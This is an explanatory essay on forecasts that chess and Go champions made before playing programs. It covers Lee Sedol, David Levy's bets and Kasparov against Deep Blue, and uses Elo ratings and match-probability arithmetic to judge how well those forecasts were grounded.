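# What champions predicted before playing machines, and why they were often wrong

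## What a champion's prediction says and how to test it

On 22 February 2016, Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional player of the board game Go, predicted that he would beat the program AlphaGo 5-0 or 4-1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He lost 4-1 in March.

Top players have publicly made such forecasts for more than fifty years. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, spoke about his chances before he met IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, and poker professionals did the same before they played Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, in 2017. Several of these players expected to win and lost. Their losses are weak evidence that champions misjudge machines, though perhaps they do. The strength of that evidence depends largely on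 what each player claimed and on how much a few games can show about who is stronger.

### Four kinds of statement

A match prediction is a player's stated expectation of the result or score of a particular contest against a machine. Lee predicted the score as well as the winner, since the two sides were to play all five games even after one of them had won three, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) noted after game two. The match shows whether the prediction was correct, but not whether the player had good grounds for it, because players seldom attach a probability. A player who says "I will win" may put the chance at 55 per cent or at 99 per cent, and a defeat would be a small surprise in the first case and a very large one in the second.

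A dated prediction gives a year by which a machine will, or will not, beat a particular player or title-holder. A single lost match before 1980 refutes "No program will beat me before 1980". "A program will beat the champion by 1980" fails only if the year ends without such a win, and even then a program strong enough to win may never have had a match. Lee came close to a dated prediction in February 2016, when he said that in a year or two it would be "really hard to guess the results". That remark has a rough date but no winner, so only a clear advantage for one side by then would count against it.

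A bet adds a stake and a second party with good reason to insist on clear terms. The odds also indicate the bettor's minimum confidence. Someone who cares only about the money must think the chance of winning the bet is above 50 per cent before betting at even money, and above 75 per cent before risking three pounds to gain one. This minimum is only approximate for champions, who may also like the attention a bet brings, but a press conference gives no minimum at all. Prize money doesn't serve the same purpose, because a player competing for a purse loses nothing extra if the forecast is wrong.

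Champions also made general remarks that machines lack something, such as intuition or creativity. On the eve of the match, Lee said that it seemed hard for AI to catch up with human intuition "yet", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He could lose to a program and still consistently maintain that it had no intuition. No result refutes a remark like this unless the speaker says what should follow from it. Undated concessions to the machine have the same defect. In Youkyung Lee's *Go master* (2016), the champion grants that computers will eventually defeat human players, but he doesn't say by when. Such remarks are good evidence of why a player expected to win or lose, but nobody can score them as right or wrong.

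### Ratings and expected scores

Judging a forecast takes some measure of how strong the two sides were. The usual one is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning. It fixes the expected score, which is the average number of points per game that a player should take from an opponent, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's:

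expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) derives the Elo formula by giving each player a positive strength S. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, S_A / (S_A + S_B), so a player who wins three games in four is three times as strong as the opponent. Strengths multiply from one level to the next and soon become unwieldy, so Elo's rating R is a logarithm of strength, with S = 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the share and dividing through by S_A gives A's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

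The expected score is 0.50 when d = 0, and about 0.64 for a lead of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400. FIDE, the world chess federation, uses a printed table instead of the formula. Its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. In the regulations FIDE (2023) approved, the table's entries for 100 and 200 points match the formula to two decimals, but the entry for 400 is 0.92.

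An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, fitted an equation for the frequency of draws to about 2.1 million tournament games. For a player rated 2,800 who has White against someone whose rating differs by 100 points, the equation gives a draw rate of about 46 per cent. An expected score of 0.64 would then consist of roughly 41 per cent wins, 46 per cent draws and 13 per cent losses. Berg also found that moving first is worth about 35 points, which the Elo formula ignores, and that human underdogs do a little better than the formula predicts when the rating gap is large. When chess programs played each other, the stronger program did better than predicted. It is unclear which way the formula errs when a human plays a program.

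A machine's rating should be trusted less than a champion's. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) wanted at least thirty games before placing reasonable confidence in a rating, and many programs had played far fewer against strong humans when a champion had to assess them. If a program has played only other programs, its rating can't be reliably compared with human ratings, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Ratings also lag behind current strength. FIDE estimates that, with the settings for established players, new results take about 75 games to replace the old ones in a rating. That lag is tolerable for a forty-year-old grandmaster, but a program may have changed completely in that time.

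### From one game to a match

Suppose player A has a 0.6 chance of beating player B in every game, no game ends in a draw, and the games do not influence each other. In a best-of-five match, A wins in three games with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. To win in four, A must lose one of the first three games, which can happen in three orders, so the probability is 3 × 0.216 × 0.4 = 0.259. To win in five, A must lose two of the first four, which can happen in six orders, so the probability is 6 × 0.216 × 0.16 = 0.207. A's total chance of winning the match is 0.683. *Winning Probability* (Sarkar, 2026) gives the general rule as p³(1 + 3q + 6q²), where p is the chance of winning one game and q is 1 − p.

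So the stronger player is more likely to win a match than a single game, and this advantage grows with the length of the match. Sarkar gives the same player, who has a 0.6 chance of winning each game, a 0.648 chance of winning a best-of-three match and a 0.710 chance of winning a best-of-seven. The table applies the best-of-five rule to the Elo values.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game (formula) | FIDE's table | Chance of winning a best-of-five without draws |
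|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The last column suits Go, where draws hardly occur, better than chess, where draws are common and make a large upset rarer. The assumption that a player has the same chance of winning every game is easy to relax. In *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series*, Dean gave home and away games different chances and found that the order of the venues did not affect the chance of winning a five-game series. The same reasoning applies to who moves first in a board game. The assumption that games are independent is harder to defend. A human may find a program's weak spot in game two and exploit it in game three, or may get tired and discouraged, and no standard correction exists for either.

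Predicting a lopsided score takes a larger rating lead to justify than predicting a win. When the players complete all five games, someone with a lead of 100 rating points wins by 5–0 or 4–1 only about 41 per cent of the time. For that score to be more likely than not, the player needs a chance of about 0.69 in each game, or a lead of about 136 rating points. If the player means that he expects to average four points out of five, the implied lead is about 240. A champion who predicts such a score is therefore making a claim about relative strength, whether or not he has worked it out, and one can compare that claim with the program's earlier results.

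### Crossover, and how fast the favourite can change

The crossover is the period in which the best machine's strength passes that of the best human, so that either side can win a match. The formula shows why forecasts made during this period can quickly become wrong. Suppose a champion is rated 100 points above a program today, which gives the champion an expected score of 0.64. If the program gains 200 points over the next year and the champion's rating stays the same, the champion's expected score falls to 0.36. The champion's chance of winning a best-of-five match without draws falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A champion who had judged the program's strength correctly a year earlier would still be wrong to expect a win.

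How long a crossover lasts depends on how fast the program improves. If the crossover starts when the program has about a one-in-ten chance of winning a best-of-five match and ends when the human's chance has fallen to the same level, it spans about 400 rating points. A program that gains 50 points a year takes eight years to cover that range, long enough for several champions to play several matches and learn from them, while one that gains 200 points a year takes two years.

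A program can gain 200 rating points without a visible breakthrough. In the training of DeepMind's Go programs, as Wise describes it, a new version replaced the old one if it won 55 per cent of a 400-game test match. That is a gain of about 35 points, so six replacements add up to more than 200. The gain may be smaller against a human, who makes different mistakes from the program's predecessor. But the developer can judge the program from hundreds of games, while the champion sees only the games the developer chose to publish, often played by an earlier version.

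### What one match can show

Underestimating the machine means giving it a lower chance or score than the evidence available before the match supported, whatever the result. A player who has good grounds for saying "I have a 60 per cent chance" will lose four times in ten without having underestimated the machine. If a player gives the machine 5 per cent when the evidence supports 40, that is a bad underestimate, but the player will still win more often than not, and few people will then go back and examine the forecast.

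The weaker side often wins short contests. *How often does the best team win? (2017)* estimates that, at a neutral ground, the better of two randomly chosen teams wins 67 per cent of games in American professional basketball and only 56 per cent in baseball. At 56 per cent a game, the better team would lose almost 40 per cent of best-of-five series. Small edges are very hard to detect in so few games. Wise estimates that detecting a 20-point lead reliably takes hundreds of games.

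A lopsided score is more informative than a narrow one. Over five games without draws, a player who is as strong as the opponent wins at most one game about 19 per cent of the time. The figure is 6 per cent for a player 100 points stronger and 41 per cent for a player 100 points weaker. A 1–4 defeat therefore makes it noticeably more likely that the machine was stronger, but the two may still have been equal.

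Sarkar shows how to make the adjustment with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability from new evidence. In his example, an observer's estimates of A's chance of winning a single game centre on two thirds before a best-of-seven series, with a fair amount of doubt. If A loses 0–4, the average estimate falls to 0.46. If A loses 3–4, it falls only to 0.56, so the observer still considers A the better side. If A wins 4–3, the estimate also falls, to 0.63, because a two-to-one favourite should have won more easily. A narrow win is therefore some evidence against a champion's forecast of a comfortable one.

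Several matches together can provide stronger evidence than one. If five players each truly had a 0.75 chance of beating their machines, and their matches were independent, all five would lose in about one of every thousand such sets. Five losses would therefore be strong evidence of a shared error, provided nobody had picked the five players because they lost. Identifying the error would still require looking at what each player knew and when.

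### Statements made before the match

A statement made and dated before the match, such as a quote in a newspaper or a bet signed by both parties, is better evidence of what a player predicted than a later recollection. A player looking back knows the result and has reasons to describe it as a complete shock or as something he half expected, though he may be honest in either case.

The exact date of a prediction can matter. In February, Lee forecast a score of 5–0 or 4–1. Fifteen days later, on the day before the first game, he said that the score might not come about and that he ought to be a little nervous, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016). Each statement is good evidence of how he felt on the day he made it. Quoting only the February forecast makes him sound surer on the eve of the match than he was, while quoting only the March remark hides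 how sure he had been. Someone recalling the statements years later could easily blend them.

Even a report with a known date needs careful reading, especially if the champion's words were translated. A version of Youkyung Lee's February report in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, ends with a correction. According to the correction, the champion had called AlphaGo's skill slightly lower than his own, not a few levels lower.

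## David Levy's bets against chess programs, 1968 to 1989

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, attended a conference on artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. At a party there he played a friendly game of chess against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, and won. McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982).

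### The terms and the other bettors

Levy would collect if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. The men shook hands on this but never wrote it down, Levy said in a 2005 interview, *Oral History of David Levy* (Newborn, 2006). That left room for a dispute, because in 1978 a program won a single game against him but not the match. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* gives the condition as defeat in a tournament match. Most of the bettors evidently understood it that way too, since three of the four paid promptly.

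The bet grew over the next few years. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was ready to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy said this would be unfair to Papert and instead accepted a £250 bet on the ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped write the chess program COKO, bet another £250. Around 1974, Michie raised his share from £250 to £500 and added a side bet that the program that beat Levy would be one Michie had helped develop. The total was then £1,250.

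ChessBase's *Computer chess history* mistakenly describes the researchers' forecast as one about the world champion. That would have been a far bolder claim than a forecast about Levy, who in 1968 was not yet an International Master, the rank below grandmaster.

Levy was earning £895 a year, so losing the original bet would have cost him nearly seven months' pay. Few people would risk that much on a small edge, so he probably put his chance of winning well above 50 per cent. In 2005 he recalled that he had been "absolutely certain". That recollection came decades later, but he also accepted further bets from three people over about six years, which supports it.

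### Why Levy expected to win

A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s. He also discounted McCarthy's expertise, because he thought that McCarthy knew computing but did not realise how difficult chess was. Both were reasonable grounds for thinking that programs were weak in 1968, but a ten-year forecast also depended on how fast they would improve, and Levy had little evidence about that.

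From 1971 Levy was master of ceremonies at the annual American tournaments for chess programs, where he watched the programmers swap ideas between rounds. In 1973 he nevertheless wrote that he would clearly win the bet and "would still win if the period were to be extended for another ten years". He went on to speculate about International Master titles and world champions, in a passage that Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints.

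| Levy's claim in 1973 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He will win the bet in 1978 | He beat Chess 4.7 in Toronto | True |
| He would also win a bet that ran to 1988 | No program beat him in a match until December 1989 | True |
| No program will gain the International Master title before the turn of the century | Deep Thought was beating grandmasters by 1988 | False as a forecast of strength |
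| An electronic world champion belongs in science fiction | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997 | False |

The second claim came close to being wrong. In August 1988, when the longer bet would have ended, Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, scored 8½ out of 12 at the U.S. Open. According to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989), it also beat Igor Ivanov, an International Master who was generally thought to be as strong as an average grandmaster. Levy did not play Deep Thought that summer, but he might well have lost if he had.

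Levy's third claim was wrong by more than a decade if it is read as a prediction of how well programs would play, which was what he was writing about. Because the claim refers to a title, a strict reader could still defend it if no federation ever awarded one to a program.

Levy was sure of the first two claims and only "tempted to speculate" about the other two, so he was more confident where he turned out to be right. He gave the lack of conceptual progress in more than twenty years as his reason for the speculation. He seems to have assumed that programs would need new ideas about chess before they could become much stronger.

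Like Levy, McCarthy assumed that a program would need new ideas to beat Levy, but he expected those ideas to arrive in time. When he sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program. He was sorry that progress had come instead from brute-force programs, which examine huge numbers of positions with little understanding of them. Neither man had expected programs to get so far without new ideas.

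### Doing nothing, very well

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying he saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977, because no program was good enough. He then played six matches in thirteen years. He gave a figure for the strength of only one opponent, Chess 4.7, so the table's entries for the others are rough.

| Date | Program | Strength | Levy's expectation | Score for Levy |
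|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1977 | Chess 4.5 | The first program he thought worth a match | To win | 1–0 |
| 1977 | Kaissa | World computer champion of 1974 | To win | 1–0 |
| 1978 | MacHack | An MIT program dating from the 1960s | To win | 1–0 |
| August–September 1978 | Chess 4.7 | At least 200 points below him, by his estimate | To win | 3½–1½ |
| 1984 | Cray Blitz | World computer champion of 1983 | To win | 4–0 |
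| December 1989 | Deep Thought | Had beaten three grandmasters | To lose, as he said afterwards | 0–4 |

Levy won these early matches with anti-computer play, choosing moves to exploit a program's known weaknesses rather than for their general strength. The main weakness was that programs could search only a limited number of moves ahead. Levy gave the example of a program that searches four moves deep and is about to lose a knight. Giving up a pawn would delay that loss until after the fourth move, where the search can't detect it, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the knight as well.

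Levy first checked that the program had no short tactical trick, a sequence of three, five or perhaps seven moves that would win material. He then made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program's search to reach. The program had no long-term plan, so it would eventually weaken its own position or move a piece away from an area that he meant to attack much later. Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, quotes Michie, who gave Levy's own name for this style as "do nothing — but do it very well". Michie added that it did not work against human masters.

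Levy also studied the habits of particular programs. He had noticed that Northwestern University's program tended to exchange a pair of knights in the Sicilian Defence, his favourite opening. The exchange left Black with an isolated rook's pawn, which the program scored as a weakness, but in that opening the pawn hardly matters and Black gains an open file for a counterattack. When Levy played one version, Chess 4.5, in Pittsburgh on 1 April 1977, he deliberately made an inferior opening move to take it out of its stored openings. It then exchanged knights as he had expected. Another version, Chess 4.7, made the same exchange more than a year later, on move eight of the second game in Toronto, and Levy won that game too.

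Ginger_GM's *The History of Computer Chess* describes each of the first three matches as a two-game contest in which Levy won the first game and the programmers defaulted the second, since he could no longer lose the match. Matches this short are weak evidence of the programs' strength. By 2005 Levy had forgotten the match with Kaissa, and his interviewer had to remind him of it.

### The Toronto match

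The match against Chess 4.7 that decided the bet began on 26 August 1978, a few days before the deadline. In the first game Levy overdid his waiting strategy and nearly lost, but drew after 64 moves. He won the next two games. With a comfortable lead, he wanted to see whether he could also beat the program in a tactical fight. He played the Latvian Gambit, a sharp and unsound opening, and lost. In the fifth game he returned to his usual method and won.

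The moves of all five games, in Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, show that Levy won three, drew one and lost one, for a final score of 3½–1½. Levy gave the same score in 2005 and said that the sixth game never took place. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, probably because they count the unplayed game as a win for him by default.

Levy's score of 3½ out of 5 against Chess 4.7 corresponds to a lead of about 147 Elo points. He thought the real gap was at least 200, because he had taken an unnecessary risk in the fourth game. His international rating was about 2,365, which puts the program at about 2,220 based on the score, or at 2,165 or less based on his estimate. Without draws, a program 200 points weaker than its opponent wins a six-game match about 3 per cent of the time, and one 150 points weaker wins about 7 per cent of the time. Levy was therefore still a strong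 favourite when the bet ran out.

Levy's lead depended heavily on how he played. He scored 3½ points in the four Toronto games in which he kept to his method, but only half a point in the two games in which he attacked. He lost the first of these, the fourth game of the Toronto match, and drew the second, a televised game against Chess 4.8 in Hamburg in February 1979, after giving up a knight in the opening. Six games are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results fit Levy's view that the program had no chance as long as he was careful.

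### A correct bet and a wrong trend

Winning a bet like Levy's is very weak evidence that the winner understood how fast programs were improving. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best program of 1968 was 1,000 points weaker than Levy. One forecaster expects programs to gain 20 points a year and another expects 80. The first expects Levy to be 800 points ahead in 1978 and the second expects 200, so both should bet on him, and both win. But the first would expect him to stay ahead for another forty years, and the second for only two and a half.

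The match score is more informative than the outcome of the bet. A player with an 800-point rating lead is expected to score 0.99 per game, and one with a 200-point lead 0.76. Levy scored 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of less than 200 points. After Toronto, anyone who had expected slow progress should have changed their mind, including those who had won bets.

Levy did change his opinion of chess programs. He wrote that the match had proved his 1968 assessment correct, but that the program was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" when he made the bet, and added, "Now nothing would surprise me (very much)." These quotations come from a biography on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap that wrongly says the drawn game was the second.

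An earlier warning came at the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974. Levy, giving live commentary, told the audience he would be very surprised if an American program sacrificed a certain piece for a positional advantage. It did so on the next move, and he later called this the first really significant jump he had seen in computer chess. Around the same time he accepted Michie's extra £250, still "supremely confident". His confidence was reasonable, since programs could be improving faster than he had thought and still be too weak to beat him by 1978.

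Levy's side bets on endgames went wrong in a similar way, as he won the first but lost the second. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS, another American program, $100 that within a year they could not make it play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly. They paid him in 1975 and admitted they had not even been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the programmers of Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. He lost that bet about a year later.

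Ken Thompson, a programmer who heard Levy's views on this ending in 1974, recalled suggesting to him that a computer could work out every position in the ending once and store the answers in a table to look up during a game. Levy dismissed the idea, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and Thompson spent about ten years building such tables. Levy was probably right that ordinary chess programs would struggle with the ending, but he hadn't allowed for a method that avoided their difficulties. He made much the same mistake in 1973, when he treated the lack of new concepts as a barrier and gave too little weight to faster computers.

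In 1979 Levy told *Omni* magazine that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer world champion "nonsense", but that he was now "absolutely sure" it would happen. He expected computers to become perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and thought the best human players would lose to sheer computing power.

The direction was right, but the figure was much too high, at least for chess. In the same interview he said that the top programs examined as many as two million positions for each move. Keene (1989), in *Roaring 80s*, puts Deep Thought's speed ten years later at a million positions a second, or 180 million in a three-minute move, which is about ninety times as many. Levy (1997) compared experts' guesses about computer chess with two extrapolations that his 1973 argument had not used, one from search speed and one from the yearly gain in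 playing strength.

### Cray Blitz and Deep Thought

In 1979 Levy bet Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, $1,000 that he would stay unbeaten for another five years. By then he had seen how strong Chess 4.7 was and how quickly programs could improve, so this forecast was better informed than his 1968 one. It proved correct in 1984, when he beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although he thought one of the wins may have been a forfeit after a hardware failure. He had prepared seriously with Danny Kopec, another International Master, and they had developed his waiting strategy further.

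Levy then stopped betting. He told Newborn that he didn't expect to lose for a while but could see signs of serious progress. Instead of betting, he offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* added $4,000. He couldn't profit from the prize, so offering it is no evidence that he still expected to win.

Early in 1989, Michie thought that Deep Thought might still be vulnerable to Levy's method. He described a 30-minute game against the program by Dominic Lawson, a former county player whose strength he put at about 2,250. After about an hour of instruction from Levy, Lawson put Deep Thought in serious danger before he ran short of time and lost. *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a newspaper column from February 1989, likewise held that even moderately strong players could trouble strong computers by doing nothing, but doing it well.

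Levy met Deep Thought in London on 12 and 13 December 1989 and lost all four games. *ComputerChess History* describes the defeat as more decisive than most people had imagined. According to Deep Thought's operator (Jansen 1989, in *Levy*), Levy seemed to have found the right approach in the second game and had gradually worked his way back to near equality. But he overlooked a tactical danger on move 36, and two moves later Deep Thought found a forced mate in twelve.

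In 1978 Levy could check for short tricks and then forget about tactics for a while. Against a program that could calculate a mate in twelve, he could no longer look far enough ahead to do this, and a slow strategy gave him many more moves on which to miss something. He also departed from that strategy in the third game, when he opened up the position on move six. Most commentators thought this unwise for a player of his tactical ability, and he resigned after 22 moves.

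The method could still work, but it now needed a much stronger player. Kasparov had beaten the same program by slow strategic pressure about two months earlier, as The Spectator reported, whereas Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, which draws on his own account of the match, "The End of an Era" (1990), attributes the defeat to rustiness and too many blunders. It also notes that Jansen told him afterwards about thirty new evaluation terms, the rules a program uses to score a position, that the team had added before the match. Levy's experience of earlier versions, including Lawson's game, was therefore a poor guide to the one he faced.

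No forecast by Levy from before the match seems to survive. In 2005 he said that he had predicted a 4–0 defeat, but in the same interview he had forgotten a whole match. The nearest evidence from the time is a post about the match by its operator, signed only Peter, which reports that Levy said after losing that he had "fully expected to lose". The bookmakers' odds had strongly favoured Levy, which would be surprising if he had publicly predicted that he would lose every game. But he had refused to bet on himself since 1984, which makes it quite believable that he expected to lose, though not that he had predicted the score.

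## Kasparov before Deep Blue and Kramnik before Deep Fritz

In January 1988, Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, was asked in Paris whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered, "No way." Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, as its developers Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues recalled in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). Kasparov continued to make forecasts about computers for the next fifteen years.

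### Forecasts up to 1996

Kasparov remained confident at first after Larsen's loss. In 1989, an interviewer for the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* reminded him of it and asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (as translated in Winter's *Chess and Computers*). He argued that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. Like Levy in 1973, he assumed that a program would need something like that intelligence to beat him.

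In October 1989 Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in New York. He found the program primitive but predicted that machines would be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ `Mates Computer* (1989). This is compatible with machines "never" beating Kasparov himself, because he was much better than most strong grandmasters. If anything, the prediction overestimated the machines. A program could already win a single game against a grandmaster, but Larsen won a four-game match against a successor of Deep Thought 2½–1½ in February 1993, as Müller and Schaeffer report in *Man Versus Machine* (2018).

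In 1994 the PC program Fritz 3 beat Kasparov at blitz, with five minutes per player for the whole game. In an interview that year, he said computers might have the upper hand in blitz within about two years. He was more hopeful about slow games, in which a human has time to steer play into positions a machine handles badly.

Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. In his book *Deep Thinking*, he claimed to have predicted a 4–2 win, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017). He did win 4–2, so this would be his most accurate forecast, but the book came out 21 years after the match, and no report of the prediction from 1996 has turned up. A 4–2 prediction implies an expected score of 0.67 per game, or a lead of about 120 rating points.

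Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), he wrote that it had sacrificed a pawn in a way he had thought no computer would. After that he avoided giving the program anything concrete to calculate, such as a way to win material or attack the king, and found that it played without a plan. He won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. Kasparov concluded that the machine's intelligence was so inflexible that he had "a few years left", but he lost to it fourteen months after the essay appeared.

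Kasparov based this forecast on his ability to work out the program's priorities and adjust to them, while it could not do the same to him. That was a good description of the match he had just won, but IBM's engineers could also study its six games, and they had more than a year to change the program before the rematch.

### What he expected in 1997

No record has turned up of Kasparov predicting a score for the 1997 match before the first game on 3 May. The closest statement to a prediction is in *Taking on Deep Blue* (1997), a Christian Science Monitor editorial of 6 May, written when each side had won a game. It reports him saying that he only had to play a computer a few times to find its weaknesses. In 1989 he had reportedly said, similarly, that he would find a way to deal with computers once they were strong enough to worry him.

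Kasparov was more explicit after losing 3½–2½. In a message to his fan club, reproduced on the web page *Deep Blue*, he admitted that he "was probably too optimistic at the start of the match". A losing player has some reason to blame his judgement rather than his chess, but two computer scientists who followed the match independently came to the same conclusion. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) took the view that he had refused to believe the machine could play much better than commercial programs. Most experts had also expected him to win comfortably.

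Kasparov had good reason to be confident in his own play. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 at Linares, one of the strongest tournaments in the world, and his rating had reached a record 2,820. But he knew very little about how strong Deep Blue had become.

### Judging Deep Blue by PC programs

Kasparov prepared by playing the best PC programs, and he said he had an enormous score against them. Grandmasters in general were still beating such programs. The Harvard Cup was an annual contest between American grandmasters and computers, with 25 minutes a side. According to Müller and Schaeffer, the humans took 84 per cent of the points in 1989 and still took 65 per cent in 1995. Most of those grandmasters were rated more than 200 points below Kasparov.

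Even these results gave human players reason to worry, because ordinary software in 1995 was doing better than the best specialized hardware had done in 1989. The 1989 field included Deep Thought and other leading research machines, while the later fields consisted mostly of PC programs. Müller and Schaeffer note that nobody knew in 1995 how the top machines would have done.

To predict his score against Deep Blue from his training results, Kasparov also needed to know how much stronger Deep Blue was than the PC programs. Suppose, hypothetically, that he scored 80 per cent against those programs. On the strength scale underlying Elo ratings, he would be four times as strong as they were. If Deep Blue was no stronger than a PC program, he could expect 4.8 points out of 6.

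But in 2003 he mentioned rumours that Deep Blue had scored 90 per cent against other programs, though no records existed, according to ChessBase's *'Deep Junior is clearly better than Deep Blue'* (2003). A machine with that score is nine times as strong as its opponents. The ratio of Kasparov's strength to Deep Blue's would then be 4 to 9, so he could expect 4/13 of the points, or about 1.8 out of 6. That is probably too pessimistic, since Berg found that the stronger of two programs does better than the Elo formula predicts. Kasparov scored 2½, between the two estimates.

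So the same training results could support a forecast of an easy win or a clear defeat. Kasparov did not have the number he needed to choose between the two forecasts, and he acted as if it were close to zero.

### What had changed, and what IBM kept from him

IBM said that the new machine was twice as fast as the old one and examined about 200 million positions a second. Two weeks before the match, Keene (1997), in *Mind-bending*, wrongly gave the figure as 1,000 million.

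According to Schaeffer and Plaat, two other changes were known before the match. IBM had remade its chess chip, presumably to make it faster and let it consider more features of a position. It had also employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time since August 1996 to test the program and improve its chess knowledge. Before the last Harvard Cup, Benjamin's record against computers in the event was fourteen wins, five draws and no losses. IBM had therefore hired one of the people who best understood how to exploit a program's weaknesses, and his job was to help remove them. Kasparov could have given this more weight even without seeing any of the program's games.

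Other work on Deep Blue came to light only afterwards. Several more grandmasters had tested the machine, including Miguel Illescas of Spain. Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher who had written a very strong backgammon program, had used neural-network methods to help tune how Deep Blue scored positions. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this scoring was the biggest advance, especially for the kinds of position that computers usually misjudged, as Kasparov was relying on Deep Blue to do.

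IBM had all of Kasparov's games, and he had asked for access to Deep Blue's and thought he had secured it. But the contract covered only games from official competitions, and the machine had played none, he told Doggers in the 2024 interview *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*. He called his failure to read the small print "very stupid". A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the United States playing exhibition games, but the public had not seen the machine he was to face.

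IBM's secrecy explains why Kasparov prepared badly, but it doesn't justify an optimistic forecast. A player who has no recent games by his opponent should allow for a wider range of possible strengths, including some well above his own. The six games from 1996 were of limited use because an earlier version of Deep Blue had played them. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, later told ChessBase that having an older version of a program can be worse than having nothing, because the player forms a picture of its style and the programmers can then change almost everything in a few months.

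### How the plan worked once

Kasparov chose anti-computer play. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (Kasparov, 1997), he described a plan to avoid early fights, play slowly, let the machine make positional mistakes, and then calculate accurately when the fight came. Levy had used a similar waiting strategy in the 1970s, though Kasparov was a far stronger player.

In the first game, none of Kasparov's pieces crossed the middle of the board. He gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, because programs tended to misjudge positions in which one side has less material but better-placed pieces, and he won the endgame. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue had played exactly as Kasparov expected, and almost everyone now predicted a rout. Benjamin, who had seen far more of the machine's games than Kasparov had, was disappointed because it had played much better in testing.

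Kasparov played Black in the second game. According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A new era*, he chose a variation of the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, that he thought the computer would not find in its database. The position was closed, with the pawns blocking one another, and programs were expected to play such positions badly. Deep Blue played this one very well. On move 37, instead of winning material with its queen, it made a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no counterplay.

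Kasparov found Deep Blue's choice of a bishop move over a queen move so hard to explain that he suggested humans might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was ordinary. Deep Blue had spent about fifteen minutes on the move, instead of its usual three, and had searched far enough to find that the queen move would give Kasparov compensation. The bishop move kept Deep Blue's advantage without that drawback.

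A player who adopts an anti-computer style falls slightly behind unless the program makes the mistakes he is waiting for. Viswanathan Anand, who had played Kasparov for the world title in 1995, wrote in a comment reproduced in *Deep Blue* that Kasparov had conceded too much territory trying to avoid positions the machine could calculate. He added that humans also play worse in unfamiliar positions.

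After underestimating Deep Blue's positional judgement, Kasparov overestimated its calculation at the end of the same game. He resigned in a position that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. He told Doggers that he would have tried the drawing move against a human but had assumed that a machine could not have overlooked it. If he had drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

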